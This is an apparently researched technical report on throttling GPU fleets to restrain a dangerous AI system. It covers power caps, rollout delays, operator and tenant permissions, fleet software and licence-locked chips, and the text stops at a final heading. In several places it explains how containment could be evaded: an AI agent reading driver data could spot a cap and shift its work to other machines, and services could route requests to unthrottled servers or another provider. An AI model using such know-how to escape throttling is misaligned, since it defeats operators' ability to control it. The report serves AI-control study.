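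Older reports that power caps barely slow jobs may not apply to heavily used GPUs. *Sustainable Supercomputing for AI* (Zhao, Samsi and colleagues, 2024) describes a cap at 60% of full power, or about 150 watts, on the V100 GPUs of an MIT supercomputer, with minimal effect on users' jobs. But the average job drew only 70 watts, and three-quarters of jobs averaged less than 95, so most users weren't working their GPUs hard enough to notice. The paper also cites a test on a busier chip, in which training the language model BERT at 150 watts took 8.5% longer.

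Under any throttle, users who notice that their jobs have slowed may ask for more GPUs to make up the difference. If a cap cut a training job's throughput by 20%, its owner would need about 25% more chips to recover the lost speed, assuming the job could use them efficiently. A limit on each chip therefore holds back a determined user only if someone also limits how many chips that user can get.

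### One slow GPU in a synchronised job

Large training runs are unusually sensitive to throttling because their GPUs have to exchange results at every step. For example, an operator might halve the clock of one GPU in a run that divides its work equally among 1,024. If 90% of that GPU's time scales with its clock, it takes 1.9 times as long to finish each step. The other 1,023 GPUs have to wait for it, so throttling less than 0.1% of the chips cuts the whole run's speed by about 47%.

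Faults produce the same effect. *Guard* (2026), which describes a system for finding slow machines in training clusters, reports a GPU whose clock fell from 1.93 to 1.38 gigahertz as it heated from 50 to 77°C. Even one GPU running below its normal clock can hold up the exchange for all the others. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (2025) looked at jobs running at less than a third of their proper speed and found that, in every case, fewer than 3% of the workers caused the slowdown. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites figures from clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs, where 59% of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs ran into slow components. Those jobs finished about 35% late on average.

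The effect is smaller when the difference between chips is small. In *Lit Silicon*, Kurzynski, Aga and Wu (2025) trained language models on servers with eight MI300X GPUs. The hottest chips ran somewhat slower, and the cooler ones waited for them. Giving each GPU its own power cap evened out the speeds and improved performance by up to 6%. Whoever controls the individual caps can therefore recover a little of the performance lost to a limit on the whole server.

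A throttled GPU might not stay in the job for long, because operators look for slow machines and replace them. They could easily mistake a deliberate throttle for a fault. How quickly they would notice depends on their monitoring, since a slow GPU often produces no error message. On the 504-GPU cluster in *From Detection to Recovery*, the operators had no record of each training step's speed and found slow machines only by comparing sessions.

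To slow a large inference service, by contrast, an operator would have to throttle most of the chips it runs on, because the service runs many separate copies of the model. When a copy is split across several GPUs, those GPUs wait for one another, so throttling one can slow that copy. The other copies still run at full speed, and the service can send new requests to them instead.

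## How fast a limit can reach a whole fleet

To slow a large inference service, a throttle order has to reach nearly all of its chips. The order goes through four stages:

- Authorisation: someone decides to throttle, and chooses which machines to slow and by how much.
- Dispatch: fleet software works out a limit for each server and sends it.
- Actuation: the server applies the limit and the chip slows down.
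- Confirmation: the operator checks that the chips really have slowed.

Engineers have mostly measured how long it takes to apply a limit once the order is given. Authorising the order may well take longer, but their tests hardly cover that step because data centres and electricity companies agree in advance what a signal will trigger. An alarm about an AI system would rarely be as clear as one of these signals, and staff would also have to find someone with the authority to slow down paying customers' work.

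### Microsoft's timings for A100 servers

Patel and colleagues published these figures for A100 servers in 2024:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Changing a power cap or clock limit in-band | A few milliseconds |
| Changing a power cap or clock limit out-of-band | Up to 40 seconds per server |
| Applying the power brake | About 5 seconds |
| Reading the power draw of a row of racks | 2 seconds |
| Deadline for shedding power in an electrical emergency | 10 seconds |

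In-band commands easily met the deadline, but a cloud company can't send them once it has handed the GPU and its driver to a tenant. Out-of-band caps and clock limits could miss the deadline by 30 seconds, which left the power brake. In their slides on the study, Patel and colleagues say the brake takes about five seconds for all the servers together, while an ordinary limit takes about 40 seconds for a single server.

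The brake acted quickly, but it cut the A100's core clock to 288 megahertz, about a fifth of its top speed. The researchers describe this as almost a halt, which is fair for compute-bound work. By the earlier formula, a job with 90% of its time tied to the clock would keep about 22% of its speed. A job with only 10% tied to the clock, as decode might have, would keep up to 72%, though at such a low clock it would probably slow down more than the formula predicts.

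Patel and colleagues also warn that out-of-band commands sometimes failed without returning either a completion message or an error. The paper gives no failure rate. An operator who got no reply couldn't tell whether the command had failed or was still on its way, and after 40 seconds would have to check the chip directly.

All of this describes a chip from 2020 and the management systems of a few years ago. NVIDIA's current fleet software sends its out-of-band commands through Redfish, a standard way of managing servers over a network. NVIDIA's guide to those commands covers its Hopper and Blackwell systems and lists the request formats, the permitted power ranges and the oldest BMC firmware that works, but not how long a server takes to respond. The old 40-second figure may be far too high for a Blackwell or Rubin server, or still about right. An operator who needs to know would have to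 time the response on the actual machines.

### Newer measurements

More recent tests show that the chips themselves can respond in about a tenth of a second. In *GridPilot*, Constantinescu and Atienza (2026) measured the delay between a simulated grid signal and a drop in power on one server with three V100s, NVIDIA's data-centre GPU from 2017. A small program waiting on a reserved processor core took about one millisecond to read the signal and look up the right cap in a precomputed table, and about five more to write the cap to all three GPUs. Power then took roughly another 90 milliseconds to fall to the new level.

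The median total was about 97 milliseconds, and the slowest of 90 trials took 101. When the researchers sent the same signal through their ordinary Python control software, the median was similar, but the slowest 1% of responses took over 250 milliseconds. Most of the extra delay came from pauses in the software, which an emergency control system would have to avoid.

Constantinescu and Atienza's small program is an in-band control, because it runs on the server's own operating system and sends its caps through the NVIDIA driver. They call it out-of-band because it bypasses the rest of their controller.

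In Luxor Technology's *Luxor Energy and Bentaus Complete First AI GPU Response* (2026), the two companies claim that their software cut the power of one live GPU running inference to about 25% of its normal level in under half a second, including the check that the cut had worked. The announcement mentions that such work can pause and resume, so the software may have paused the job instead of slowing the chip.

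National Grid, which runs electricity networks in Britain, tested Emerald AI's software on a small cluster of 96 Blackwell Ultra GPUs at a London data centre. T&D World's *UK Trial Demonstrates Data Centers Can Adjust Electricity Demand Using AI Technology* (2026) reports over 200 simulated grid events, with load reductions of up to 40%. In one event, the system reduced its load by about 30% within 30 seconds. ServerNews' *National Grid и Emerald AI успешно умерили энергетические аппетиты британского ИИ ЦОД*, a Russian trade report, says the trial took place over five days in December 2025 and the software held some reductions for up to 10 hours.

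The 30 seconds covers a whole cluster and includes the time the software took to choose which jobs to slow. Neither report explains how the commands reached the GPUs. In an earlier test, the same company's software used in-band power caps and also paused jobs. The London result therefore can't be compared with Microsoft's 40 seconds, and it doesn't show how fast a cloud company could throttle Blackwell servers whose drivers belong to its tenants.

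### POLCA: throttling before the emergency

Patel and colleagues had to work around these slow commands when they designed POLCA, a scheme for fitting more servers onto one power supply. POLCA works because inference servers rarely all draw full power at once, and it slows some of them when demand rises too far.

POLCA measures the power of a whole row of racks and acts in stages:

| Power draw of the row | Low-priority work | High-priority work |
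|---|---|---|
| Below 80% of the supply | No limit | No limit |
| From 80% | 1,275 MHz | No limit |
| From 89% | 1,110 MHz | 1,305 MHz, if the first cut is not enough |
| Supply limit | Power brake, 288 MHz | Power brake, 288 MHz |

The 89% threshold follows from the 40-second delay. In Microsoft's production inference clusters, power rose by at most about 12% of the supply within 40 seconds. An operator who sends the stronger limits at 89% can therefore expect most of them to take effect before the row runs out of power. POLCA lifts each limit only when power has dropped 5% below the threshold that triggered it. This gap keeps the servers from repeatedly speeding up, crossing the threshold and slowing down again.

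Patel and colleagues tested POLCA only in a simulation of a 40-server row, using requests generated to match six weeks of production power data. POLCA allowed 30% more servers without using the brake, and low-priority work lost less than 2% of its throughput. When the researchers made every job draw 5% more power than expected, POLCA still used the brake less often than the simpler schemes they compared it with.

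An operator worried about a dangerous AI system could copy POLCA in applying a mild limit at the first warning and a harsh one later. But POLCA monitors power, which climbs towards a known maximum at a known rate, and nothing comparable measures how close an AI agent is to causing harm. POLCA's ordinary limits are also too gentle for this purpose, because at 1,110 megahertz a job that spends 90% of its time on work limited by clock speed still runs at about 80% of full speed.

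### NVIDIA's Dynamic Power Software

NVIDIA's Dynamic Power Software (DPS), earlier called Domain Power Service, is a newer system for managing power across a whole data centre. The operator describes the site as a tree, from the utility connection through the racks and servers to each GPU, and sets a power budget for each part. According to NVIDIA, DPS then continuously collects power readings, finds power that some GPUs aren't using, moves it to others and checks that the total stays within budget.

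The same software can impose a lower limit on the whole site. NVIDIA's *Managing Power Constraints* gives an example in which a site's normal limit of 10 megawatts is scheduled to drop to 6 megawatts from 4 to 7 p.m. DPS spreads the cut over the GPUs and sends each server its share through the BMC. At 7 p.m., the limit automatically returns to 10 megawatts. An operator holding back a dangerous system for an uncertain length of time would have to choose the end time carefully.

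If two scheduled limits overlap in DPS, the one entered later applies. In the example, an 8-megawatt limit scheduled for 5 to 6 p.m. replaces the stricter 6-megawatt limit for that hour. A routine limit could therefore override an emergency limit entered before it. On a single GPU, by contrast, the lowest power cap applies.

DPS currently has only one strategy for meeting a limit, called "best effort", which lowers the power of jobs that take part in dynamic power management without ending any job. If that isn't enough, the site stays above its target. This can easily happen when the target requires a deep cut, because each chip has a minimum cap. NVIDIA's examples show a 200-watt minimum for both the 700-watt H100 and the B200. A site with 100,000 H100s could cut its GPU power from 70 megawatts to 20 with caps alone, but would have to stop jobs to go lower.

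DPS reports the target and actual power draw side by side, with a flag that shows whether it is still making adjustments. These readings are a better guide than the reply to the original command, which confirms only that DPS has accepted the schedule.

NVIDIA promises only a best-effort response to power emergencies from DPS, which it offers as a developer preview. It warns against using DPS in production except as part of an authorised collaboration, and its suggested pilot covers four racks.

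### Working out a limit for every chip

Before the fleet manager can send out power limits, it has to calculate one for each chip. An equal cut for every chip is trivial to calculate. The calculation gets harder when some jobs have priority, when a rack's power limit is below the combined maximum draw of its servers, or when a contract guarantees a tenant a minimum level of power.

*nvPAX* (Sivan, Shabat and Shkolnisky, 2026) describes an algorithm for this problem. Working down from the highest-priority chips, it sets each chip's power limit as close as possible to the requested power. It then divides any spare power fairly among the chips that are running jobs and gives whatever is left to the idle ones. At every step, the allocation must stay within the limits of each rack, hall and contract.

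NVIDIA researchers tested nvPAX on three days of power readings from a data centre with more than 12,000 H100s. Each calculation took 265 milliseconds on average. On artificial data centres with up to 100,000 devices, the calculation took about 14 times as long for ten times as many devices. Scaling the H100 result at that rate gives roughly three seconds for 100,000 GPUs, which is a small part of the total time when each server takes tens of seconds to respond.

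Waiting for the algorithm's next run could add more delay than the calculation itself. Sivan and colleagues expect a power management system to run nvPAX at regular intervals, such as every 30 seconds. At that interval, an order that arrived just after one calculation would wait almost 30 seconds for the next, though an operator could shorten the interval. So far nvPAX has run only in simulation, and its designers plan to build it into DPS.

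nvPAX also pursues the opposite aim from someone who wants to restrain an AI system. It hands out as much of the available power as it can and protects important jobs first. It would also refuse a plan that broke a tenant's guaranteed minimum. An emergency limit would need the operator to change those priorities and contract terms in the software beforehand.

*EMPower*, a research proposal by Park, Stavrinos and colleagues for controlling power across cloud data centres, names scale as one of the main obstacles. The system would have to read and control millions of processors and other devices of many kinds quickly enough. They propose passing a power budget down through the network, with each level dividing its share among the machines below it, so that a central controller doesn't have to contact every server itself.

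Companies have long done something similar with ordinary processors. Sivan and colleagues cite Dynamo, a system that Facebook engineers described in 2016. It coordinated power limits across the company's data centres and slowed lower-priority work when power was short. A100s lacked the fast, reliable out-of-band power controls that ordinary server processors had.

### The Phoenix test

The most detailed public test on a working GPU cluster took place at an Oracle cloud data centre in Phoenix, Arizona, in May 2025. Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues used Emerald AI's software to control 256 A100s in 32 servers (*Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets*, 2025). The local electricity companies wanted the cluster to cut its power by 25% during peak demand, ramp down over 15 minutes, hold the cut for three hours and ramp back up over another 15 minutes.

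The cluster met these requirements on both days. The jobs were a mix of training, fine-tuning and inference, and the researchers had sorted them by how much delay their users would accept. Some jobs could lose up to 50% of their average throughput, others up to 25% or 10%, and the strictest group none. The software left the jobs in that group alone. Every job stayed within its limit throughout the trial, which comprised 33 experiments and 212 jobs.

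Throttling accounted for only part of this. On 3 May, the software combined power caps with pausing some jobs. On 1 May, it paused jobs or gave them fewer GPUs, without using any power caps.

When it did use caps, a central program wrote the new value to a shared store. A small process on each server watched the store and ran `nvidia-smi -pl` when the value changed. All 32 servers could act at about the same time, avoiding the long queue of commands that would form if a central controller handled them in batches. However, the method needs a cooperative process inside every server's operating system.

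The test shows that an operator can make a moderate, accurate and lasting cut across a cluster. It gives little evidence of how fast a cut could be, because the electricity companies asked for a slow ramp. In a separate re-enactment of a 2020 power emergency in California, the software cut power by 15% and then by a further 10%, but Colangelo and colleagues plot only five-minute averages of the power, which hide any faster changes.

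The companies had good reason to ask for gradual changes, because a sudden drop in demand can disturb an electrical system almost as much as a sudden rise. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* explains that large training runs already produce swings of tens or hundreds of megawatts when thousands of GPUs pause together, which can trip protective equipment. Cutting 100,000 GPUs from 700 watts to 200 would remove 50 megawatts of demand. An operator who could do that in five seconds might still spread it over several minutes.

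### A fleet of 100,000 GPUs

An invented example shows how the delays add up. Suppose a company has 100,000 GPUs in 12,500 servers, each server takes 40 seconds to apply an out-of-band limit, and the fleet manager can handle 500 servers at a time. It then needs 25 rounds of 40 seconds, or 1,000 seconds, which is about 17 minutes. If r is the time per server, N the number of servers and c the number handled at once, then

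rollout time = r · N / c

as long as c divides N evenly. The table shows how much the answer depends on the assumptions.

| Servers handled at once | Time per server | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 40 seconds | 16 minutes 40 seconds |
| 2,500 | 40 seconds | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| 12,500 | 40 seconds | 40 seconds |
| 500 | 5 seconds | 2 minutes 5 seconds |

Applying the limit to more servers at once speeds up the rollout as much as faster hardware does. An operator might still prefer small batches, to protect the electrical supply or to catch a mistaken order before it slows every customer.

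If 1% of the commands fail silently, the limit misses 125 servers, and their 1,000 GPUs keep running at full speed. This gap matters for inference because, in Patel and colleagues' tests, one server with eight GPUs could run a model with 176 billion parameters. The missed servers could therefore hold 125 full copies of a model that size. A service that sends requests to its fastest servers would use the missed servers heavily.

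The 1,000 missed GPUs would matter much less in a synchronised training run across the same fleet, because they would have to wait for the throttled ones. The whole run would slow after about 40 seconds, when the first servers applied the limit. An operator can therefore slow one large training run much sooner than a large inference service.

The operator has to check every machine to find the missed servers. Patel and colleagues reported that an out-of-band power reading on A100 servers took at least five seconds per GPU. If each server took five seconds in total, checking the fleet in batches of 500 would add about two minutes. Sending the command again to the 125 missed servers would take another 40 seconds and, if the failures were random, leave about one server at full speed. If a fault in those servers' firmware caused the failures, the second attempt would fail too.

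A power meter on each row of racks would be quicker to read but could miss a single server that the limit didn't reach. If a limit halves the draw of a 40-server row, one server left unthrottled raises the row's total by only 2.5%. In Microsoft's inference clusters, the total sometimes moved by as much as 9% within two seconds anyway.

The operator also has to check that the chip is running within the limit, because a server may simply return the value that someone requested. *Edge-Inference Governors Need Memory-Clock State* (2026) found this problem on a small chip for devices outside data centres. Software read the memory clock speed from the firmware's own records, so the researchers had to use a separate counter to measure the real speed. A new setting took about five milliseconds to change the GPU clock and eight to change the memory clock. Data-centre GPUs may behave differently, but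 measured clock speed, power draw and job throughput are safer evidence than the stored setting.

### Firmware updates

A company could also slow its chips by installing new firmware with a lower limit built in. This would take much longer than sending a command, because someone has to write the update, test it on each model of chip and get the vendor to sign it. The operator then has to install it on every server. New GPU firmware generally takes effect only after a reset, so the operator has to stop the jobs first.

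If installing the update and restarting took 30 minutes per server (another invented figure), updating the same fleet in batches of 500 would take 12.5 hours, plus the time to prepare the update. Firmware could make a limit harder to remove, but it is a poor response to an emergency already under way. The proposed chips that need a renewable licence would avoid this rollout because they would contain the check from the start.

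According to NVIDIA, DPS can control H100 and H200 servers only if their BMC firmware is version 24.0.0 or later, and Blackwell servers need 25.0.0. An operator with older firmware would have to update it before an emergency to be able to use DPS.

### Several companies at once

A dangerous AI system might run in the data centres of several cloud companies. If they all received a request to throttle it at the same time and acted in parallel, the slowest company would determine the total time. If four companies finished in 17 minutes but a fifth spent two hours deciding whether to act, throttling the whole system would take at least two hours.

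Differences in equipment would also delay a fleet-wide limit. Patel and colleagues complained in 2024 that out-of-band controls for GPUs weren't standardised between vendors. Redfish has helped standardise the basic connection, but even NVIDIA's own servers need different commands. DPS can set one limit for all the GPUs in an H100 server, but it sends a separate request for each GPU in a B200 server. For 100,000 GPUs in eight-GPU servers, that means 12,500 requests with H100s and 100,000 with B200s. DPS also needs a username and password for each BMC, which a company would be unlikely to give an outsider.

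Settings don't always carry over from one fleet to another. Oracle found that the thresholds for its power-smoothing software varied with the GPU model, driver and firmware, and now calibrates them for each machine or type of hardware. A common order such as "lock every core clock at 600 megahertz" would be easier to apply across fleets than a power cap, because the same cap in watts slows some chips far more than others. Google's TPUs and other chips that don't use NVIDIA's controls would still need a separate version of the order.

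Meanwhile, a service can move its work to another data centre. ServerNews reports that Emerald AI has shifted inference from one Oracle data centre to another, adding only about 10 milliseconds of delay. That test moved work within one company to save power, but a service with accounts at two cloud companies could send its requests to the one that hadn't yet throttled its accelerators.

The closest thing to a shared channel is coming from the electricity industry. *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance* (Parker, 2026) announced that the three companies had founded a group in September 2026 to promote data centres that adjust their power use to grid conditions. If many operators connect their fleet software to grid signals, one message could lower power at many sites within minutes. But the signal would only be a request to draw less power from the grid. Each operator would still choose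 which jobs to slow, and could comply by pausing harmless work or switching to batteries while a dangerous job ran at full speed.

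## Who can set and lift a limit inside a data centre

Anyone with administrator rights over the driver or the BMC can set and remove limits through it. Who holds those rights depends on how the servers are hosted and rented.

### Four hosting arrangements

| Arrangement | Who controls the driver | Who controls the BMC | Who can't lift the operator's out-of-band limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lab or cloud company runs its own models | Operator | Operator | Staff without administrator rights |
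| Managed AI service | Operator | Operator | Customers |
| Rented virtual machine | Tenant | Operator | Tenant |
| Rented bare-metal server | Tenant | Usually the operator | Tenant, unless it has a BMC account |

Even in a company that runs its own models, most people who use the chips can't change a limit. Researchers submit jobs to a scheduler, the program that decides which servers will run them, and usually don't have root access to those servers. Administrators have it, and can raise a cap as easily as lower it. An AI lab that rents its servers, however large, has only a tenant's controls.

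In a managed service such as Azure OpenAI or Google's Vertex AI, customers send requests to a model, or upload their own, and the provider runs it. Customers have no access to the driver. Patel and colleagues point out that the provider can also see which models it is running, whereas it cannot see inside a customer's virtual machine. A provider that knows where a model runs can slow that model without slowing the others.

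One department may still control the servers while another knows what runs on them. According to Patel and colleagues, infrastructure teams tend to treat virtual machines as black boxes even when the service inside belongs to their own company. In an emergency, the people who can send commands to the BMCs might have to ask the service team which servers to slow.

A tenant who rents a bare-metal server gets a whole physical machine with none of the provider's software running on it. The tenant installs the operating system and has root rights from the start. The provider normally keeps control of the BMC, because it needs a way to restart the machine and take it back when the rental ends. If the contract gives the tenant an administrator account on the BMC, the tenant can change limits through both the operating system and the BMC, so a limit set by the provider no longer binds the tenant.

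### GPU passthrough

A cloud server that hosts virtual machines runs a hypervisor, the program that creates them and keeps them apart. Cloud companies mostly use passthrough, in which the hypervisor assigns a physical GPU to one virtual machine. The operating system inside that machine loads the NVIDIA driver and communicates with the chip directly, so the hypervisor does not inspect each command, as it could if it were placed between the virtual machine and the GPU.

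Passthrough keeps the GPU close to full speed, but it leaves the provider without a driver attached to the chip, so the provider can't run nvidia-smi on its own GPU. The tenant can, because it has root rights inside its virtual machine.

Patel and colleagues relied on this for their measurements, working as ordinary cloud users on two virtual machines with eight A100s each. From inside the virtual machines, they set power caps between 300 and 400 watts and locked the core clock at values between 1.1 and 1.4 gigahertz.

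The provider can still cap power, limit the core clock or apply the power brake out-of-band, though more slowly than the tenant can act in-band.

Not every operator can use this path immediately. *Node Card Power Management*, a guide to HPE's Cray systems, warns that operators have to enable power limiting on a server first and may need to buy extra licences. Lenovo's BMCs also offer a power limit for each GPU, and *GET*, a Lenovo reference page, lists the limit's two possible modes as "Disabled" and "Manual". An operator that plans to throttle in an emergency should check beforehand whether the function is on.

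Passthrough also prevents a provider from slowing a single job in a virtual machine, because the provider can't see the jobs. If it suspects one of them, it has to slow the GPU and everything the tenant runs on it.

### When operator and tenant set different values

Under NVIDIA's rule, the lowest power cap on a chip applies, whoever set it. Either the operator or the tenant can therefore slow a chip alone, but if both have capped it, both must raise their caps to restore full speed. Suppose an operator caps a 700-watt GPU at 400 watts through the BMC. If the tenant sets a 700-watt cap with nvidia-smi, the chip stays at 400 watts, but if the tenant sets 300, the chip drops to 300. If the operator later raises its own cap to 700, the chip stays at 300 until the tenant raises the in-band cap too.

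NVIDIA's documents indicate that a tenant can't reverse an out-of-band cap with in-band commands, which change or reset limits set through the driver. NVIDIA's guide to its Redfish interface lists the action that clears an out-of-band limit as a BMC command. Using it requires a BMC account, which root rights on the server don't include.

This evidence comes from the vendor's manuals, and independent tests would make it stronger. Two user reports are consistent with the rule but don't prove it. The Grace Hopper owner who could lower a 700-watt limit but not raise it never established the cause. In *A100-SXM-80GB A100 Enforced Power Limit different from server to server*, a thread on NVIDIA's forum, a user with about 30 servers found that 10 of them were holding their GPUs to 350 watts, although the software setting was 400 watts on all of them. Something other than that setting was limiting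 the GPUs, but the user didn't know what.

NVIDIA's rule for combining in-band and out-of-band limits covers only power, so an operator that wants to cap a tenant's clock speed through the BMC should first test whether the cap holds if the tenant locks the clock at a higher value.

When requested power profiles conflict on a Blackwell chip, NVIDIA software called an arbitrator selects between them and reports the chosen settings to the user. It can select a higher-priority profile even if that profile allows more power, so an operator that needs a firm ceiling should set a power cap.

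NVIDIA prevents tenants from changing at least one power setting. nvidia-smi displays this setting, a percentage called the EDPp multiplier, but neither nvidia-smi nor NVML can change it. The manual reserves it for system administrators, and the command to reset it is also on the BMC side.

### What the tenant can see

An operator can't easily hide a power cap from a tenant who looks for one. NVML has one query for the limit that software requested and another for the limit in force, which takes every source into account, including the out-of-band interface, according to NVIDIA's *Device Queries*. If the limit in force is lower than the requested one, something other than the driver setting is restricting the chip's power.

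The labels in nvidia-smi are less helpful because their definitions in NVIDIA's manual seem swapped. For a GPU, the manual defines "Current Power Limit" as the value that software asked for and "Requested Power Limit" as the value in force, but it uses the words the other way round for a whole module. A tenant who wants to be sure can use the NVML query.

This openness is a drawback if the operator is trying to contain a dangerous system. An AI agent with access to the driver's readings could notice the cap as soon as it took effect and move its work to other machines. But the openness also lets a customer whose jobs have slowed tell a deliberate cap from a fault and ask the provider about it.

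### When the operator's own limits conflict

Between operator and tenant, the stricter power cap wins. The operator's own management software doesn't always work that way.

Patel and colleagues complained in 2024 that no single control covered a whole GPU server, so operators had to limit its processors and GPUs separately. NVIDIA's newer servers have one. On the DGX B300, a server with eight Blackwell Ultra GPUs, the BMC stores power policies in groups called domains. NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support* gives an example of a domain with a maximum of 6,000 watts, of which the GPUs may use 70%. That comes to 4,200 watts, or 525 watts per GPU if the BMC shares it equally. The example also sets a 5,000-watt ceiling for the GPUs together, which has no effect because the 70% limit is lower.

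A power limit on the server sets an ordinary cap on each chip. In another of NVIDIA's examples, an administrator limits a server to 6,000 watts, which lowers the limit on a GPU from its default of 700 watts to 562.

The BMC can store many domains, but it lists only one as active. Activating a looser domain therefore presumably replaces the stricter one instead of combining with it. Overlapping schedules in DPS, NVIDIA's fleet software, have a similar weakness.

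People and software can also overwrite each other's limits. On H100 and H200 servers, NVIDIA has DPS create its own domain for the power it manages. On B200 servers, DPS sets a value directly on each GPU, the same value an engineer would change by hand. If an engineer sets an emergency cap on a server that DPS also controls, DPS may replace it the next time it redistributes power. It is safer to enter the emergency limit in DPS, or to remove the server from its control first.

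### How an operator's limit ends

The simplest way for an administrator to lift a limit is to send a command that writes a higher value to the BMC or clears the out-of-band limit. NVIDIA's example requests need only the BMC's address, a username and a password. They have no waiting period and no field for a second person's approval, so an operator that wants either has to add it in its own software.

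In-band limits end when the driver reloads or the server reboots, so routine maintenance at a company running its own models could lift one by accident. A company that rents out GPUs can't use in-band limits to restrain a tenant, because the tenant decides when the driver reloads.

NVIDIA does not specify in its guides to power capping and the Redfish interface whether out-of-band limits survive a restart, and this might vary between server models. An operator should read the limit back after every restart of the server or the BMC, and after any maintenance that resets the BMC to factory settings.

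A limit can also end without anyone touching the server, as scheduled limits in DPS do. The BMC on the DGX B300 has built-in policies that set the server's total power budget according to how many power supplies are running. Administrators can read these policies but not change them. One policy, "Limp", allows 6,000 watts with two supplies. The policy in effect also determines which domain the BMC selects, so a different limit could apply to the GPUs when a supply fails or comes back.

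A domain can be enabled without its limit being in effect, and the BMC reports the two states separately. In NVIDIA's example of a newly created domain, the reply shows it as enabled but not in effect. An administrator who checked only whether the domain was enabled would wrongly think that the server was under a limit.

### Why these limits bind tenants and not operators

In each of the four arrangements, the party that can impose a limit can also remove it. An out-of-band cap therefore restrains a tenant, which has no account on the BMC, but not the operator, which can lift the cap with the same command it used to set it.

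This is enough for some dangers. If a cloud company discovers that a customer's AI agent is attacking other computers, the company can hold the customer's GPUs at 200 watts for as long as it likes. The customer, as a separate party, may object or move elsewhere, but it can't lift the cap from inside its virtual machine.

The case is different when a lab runs a powerful model on its own servers. Its managers could throttle the model because of a warning sign, then lift the limit if the delay would make them miss a product launch. Nothing in the chip would stop them. An outside body that had asked for the throttle would have to rely on the lab's word or on the law. Only a limit that someone else controls would bind the lab, which is the aim of proposed chips that need a renewable licence.

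An AI system is subject to the same access rules as any other user of the servers. A model that runs as an ordinary job, without administrator rights, can't change the caps on its chips. If its developer uses it to manage the data centre, it may have the same powers as the staff. Any limit relies on the soundness of the management system that controls it.

### Safeguards inside the operator's company

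Operators can still make it harder for one employee, one stolen password or one mistake to lift a limit.

The obvious first step is to restrict what each account can do. NVIDIA's BMCs support accounts with different privileges, so a technician can read temperatures without being able to change power policies. A provider that rents out bare-metal servers must also keep tenants from accessing BMC accounts and the network that connects to the BMCs.

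Fleet software needs powerful access to thousands of BMCs, which makes its account a security risk. An operator can put a gateway in front of the BMCs to check each request against a list of permitted actions. The list might let the power software read anything but change only power settings, so it could not install firmware or create accounts.

A list of this kind cannot allow someone to lower a power cap without also allowing them to raise it, because both actions use the same request and differ only in the number of watts. To permit only lowering, the gateway would have to compare the requested number with the limit in force.

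An operator could apply the same division to two-person approval, letting any engineer on duty impose an emergency limit but requiring two people to lift it. Customers would then wait longer for full speed after a false alarm. The rule still suits emergencies, because a limit that comes too late may be useless, while one that lasts an extra hour usually does little harm.

Logs show who changed a limit, but they don't prevent the change. The BMC records events, and its power report gives the active domain, the limit on each GPU and the state of the power brake, with the time of each reading. An operator should copy these records promptly to a system that the BMC's administrators can't edit, because the person who lifts a limit might otherwise be able to delete the evidence.

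All of these readings come from the equipment that applies the limit. A separate meter on the server's power supply line gives evidence that doesn't depend on the BMC. Capping eight 700-watt GPUs at 200 watts each lowers their maximum combined draw from 5,600 watts to 1,600. If someone then lifts the caps while the GPUs are busy, the meter could show a rise of up to 4,000 watts, whatever the BMC reports.

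A meter is less useful for checking a clock limit than a power cap, because a clock limit has no fixed value in watts. It also can't distinguish a throttled server from an idle one, and it detects a lifted cap only once the chips draw more power. Its main advantage is that someone other than the operator can own it. A landlord or an electricity company with its own meter could notice that an operator had broken a promised power limit, but couldn't restore the limit on the chips.

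## Proposed chips that stop without a valid licence

*Secure, Governable Chips*, published in January 2024 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes adding a hardened security module to every high-performance AI chip made for data centres. The module would check that the chip has valid, up-to-date firmware and software and, where the rules require one, a current usage licence. If a check failed, the module would block the chip from operating.

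The manufacturer or a regulator would issue the licence and renew it periodically. An operator can lift today's power caps through the BMC but couldn't renew this licence, because signing one requires a private cryptographic key held by the issuer. Governments and companies disagree about who should hold that key.

CNAS mainly had export controls in mind, since a smuggled chip would stop working when its licence ran out. The firmware check would also require owners to install the fix for a security flaw before their chips would run again.

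Chip makers already sell much of the technology these chips would need. iPhones use it to block unauthorised apps, and Google uses it to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Those products rarely have to withstand a well-funded owner who can take the chip apart, so CNAS wants stronger protection against tampering before anyone relies on the module.

The module either lets a chip run or blocks it, but the firmware it verifies could enforce narrower limits, which might include a lower speed.

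### Licensing through a firmware update

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes how a firmware update could add licensing to chips that companies already own. The licence is a small file containing the chip's ID, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. A regulator signs the file with its private key. The chip's firmware contains the matching public key, which can check a signature but can't create one.

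The process has five steps:

1. When the chip starts, it checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware, then looks in its local memory for an unused licence.
2. It checks that the licence is for this chip, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is plausible and that the regulator's signature is genuine.
3. If the licence passes, the chip permanently records the number, adds the allowance to a meter and runs normally.
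4. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.
5. If it finds none, it reports an error and does no more computing until the owner supplies one.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. An A100 would use these up in 8.2 days at its top clock of 1,410 megahertz. At 210 megahertz, the same licence would last 55 days, because the meter counts cycles rather than days.

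The chips themselves do not need an internet connection to be licensed. An owner could email the regulator a list of chip IDs and load the signed licence files by hand. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for disconnected chips, in which the hardware checks licences locally and owners renew them when a connection or a physical delivery is available.

The chip needs memory that its owner can't rewrite, because otherwise the owner could restore an old copy and use the same licence again. Petrie suggests recording used licences in eFuses, tiny links that a chip can burn but never restore, and guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of them free. If each licence burned one fuse, a chip with 60 free fuses and a five-year working life would need licences of about 30 days. Daily licences could therefore be impractical on existing hardware in this version.

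For chips without suitable memory, Petrie describes a challenge-and-reply variant. When the chip starts, it generates a request containing random data. The owner passes this to the regulator, which signs it and sends it back. The chip checks the signature and allows a set number of operations before it needs a new reply. An old reply won't work again because each request contains different random data. This variant is more complicated, but it removes the limit on the number of licences.

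Petrie chose clock cycles partly because he wanted only to enable or disable chips. He expected that a later firmware update could add finer control, which seems plausible for speed in particular because firmware already sets the clock.

### Thousands of locks in the silicon

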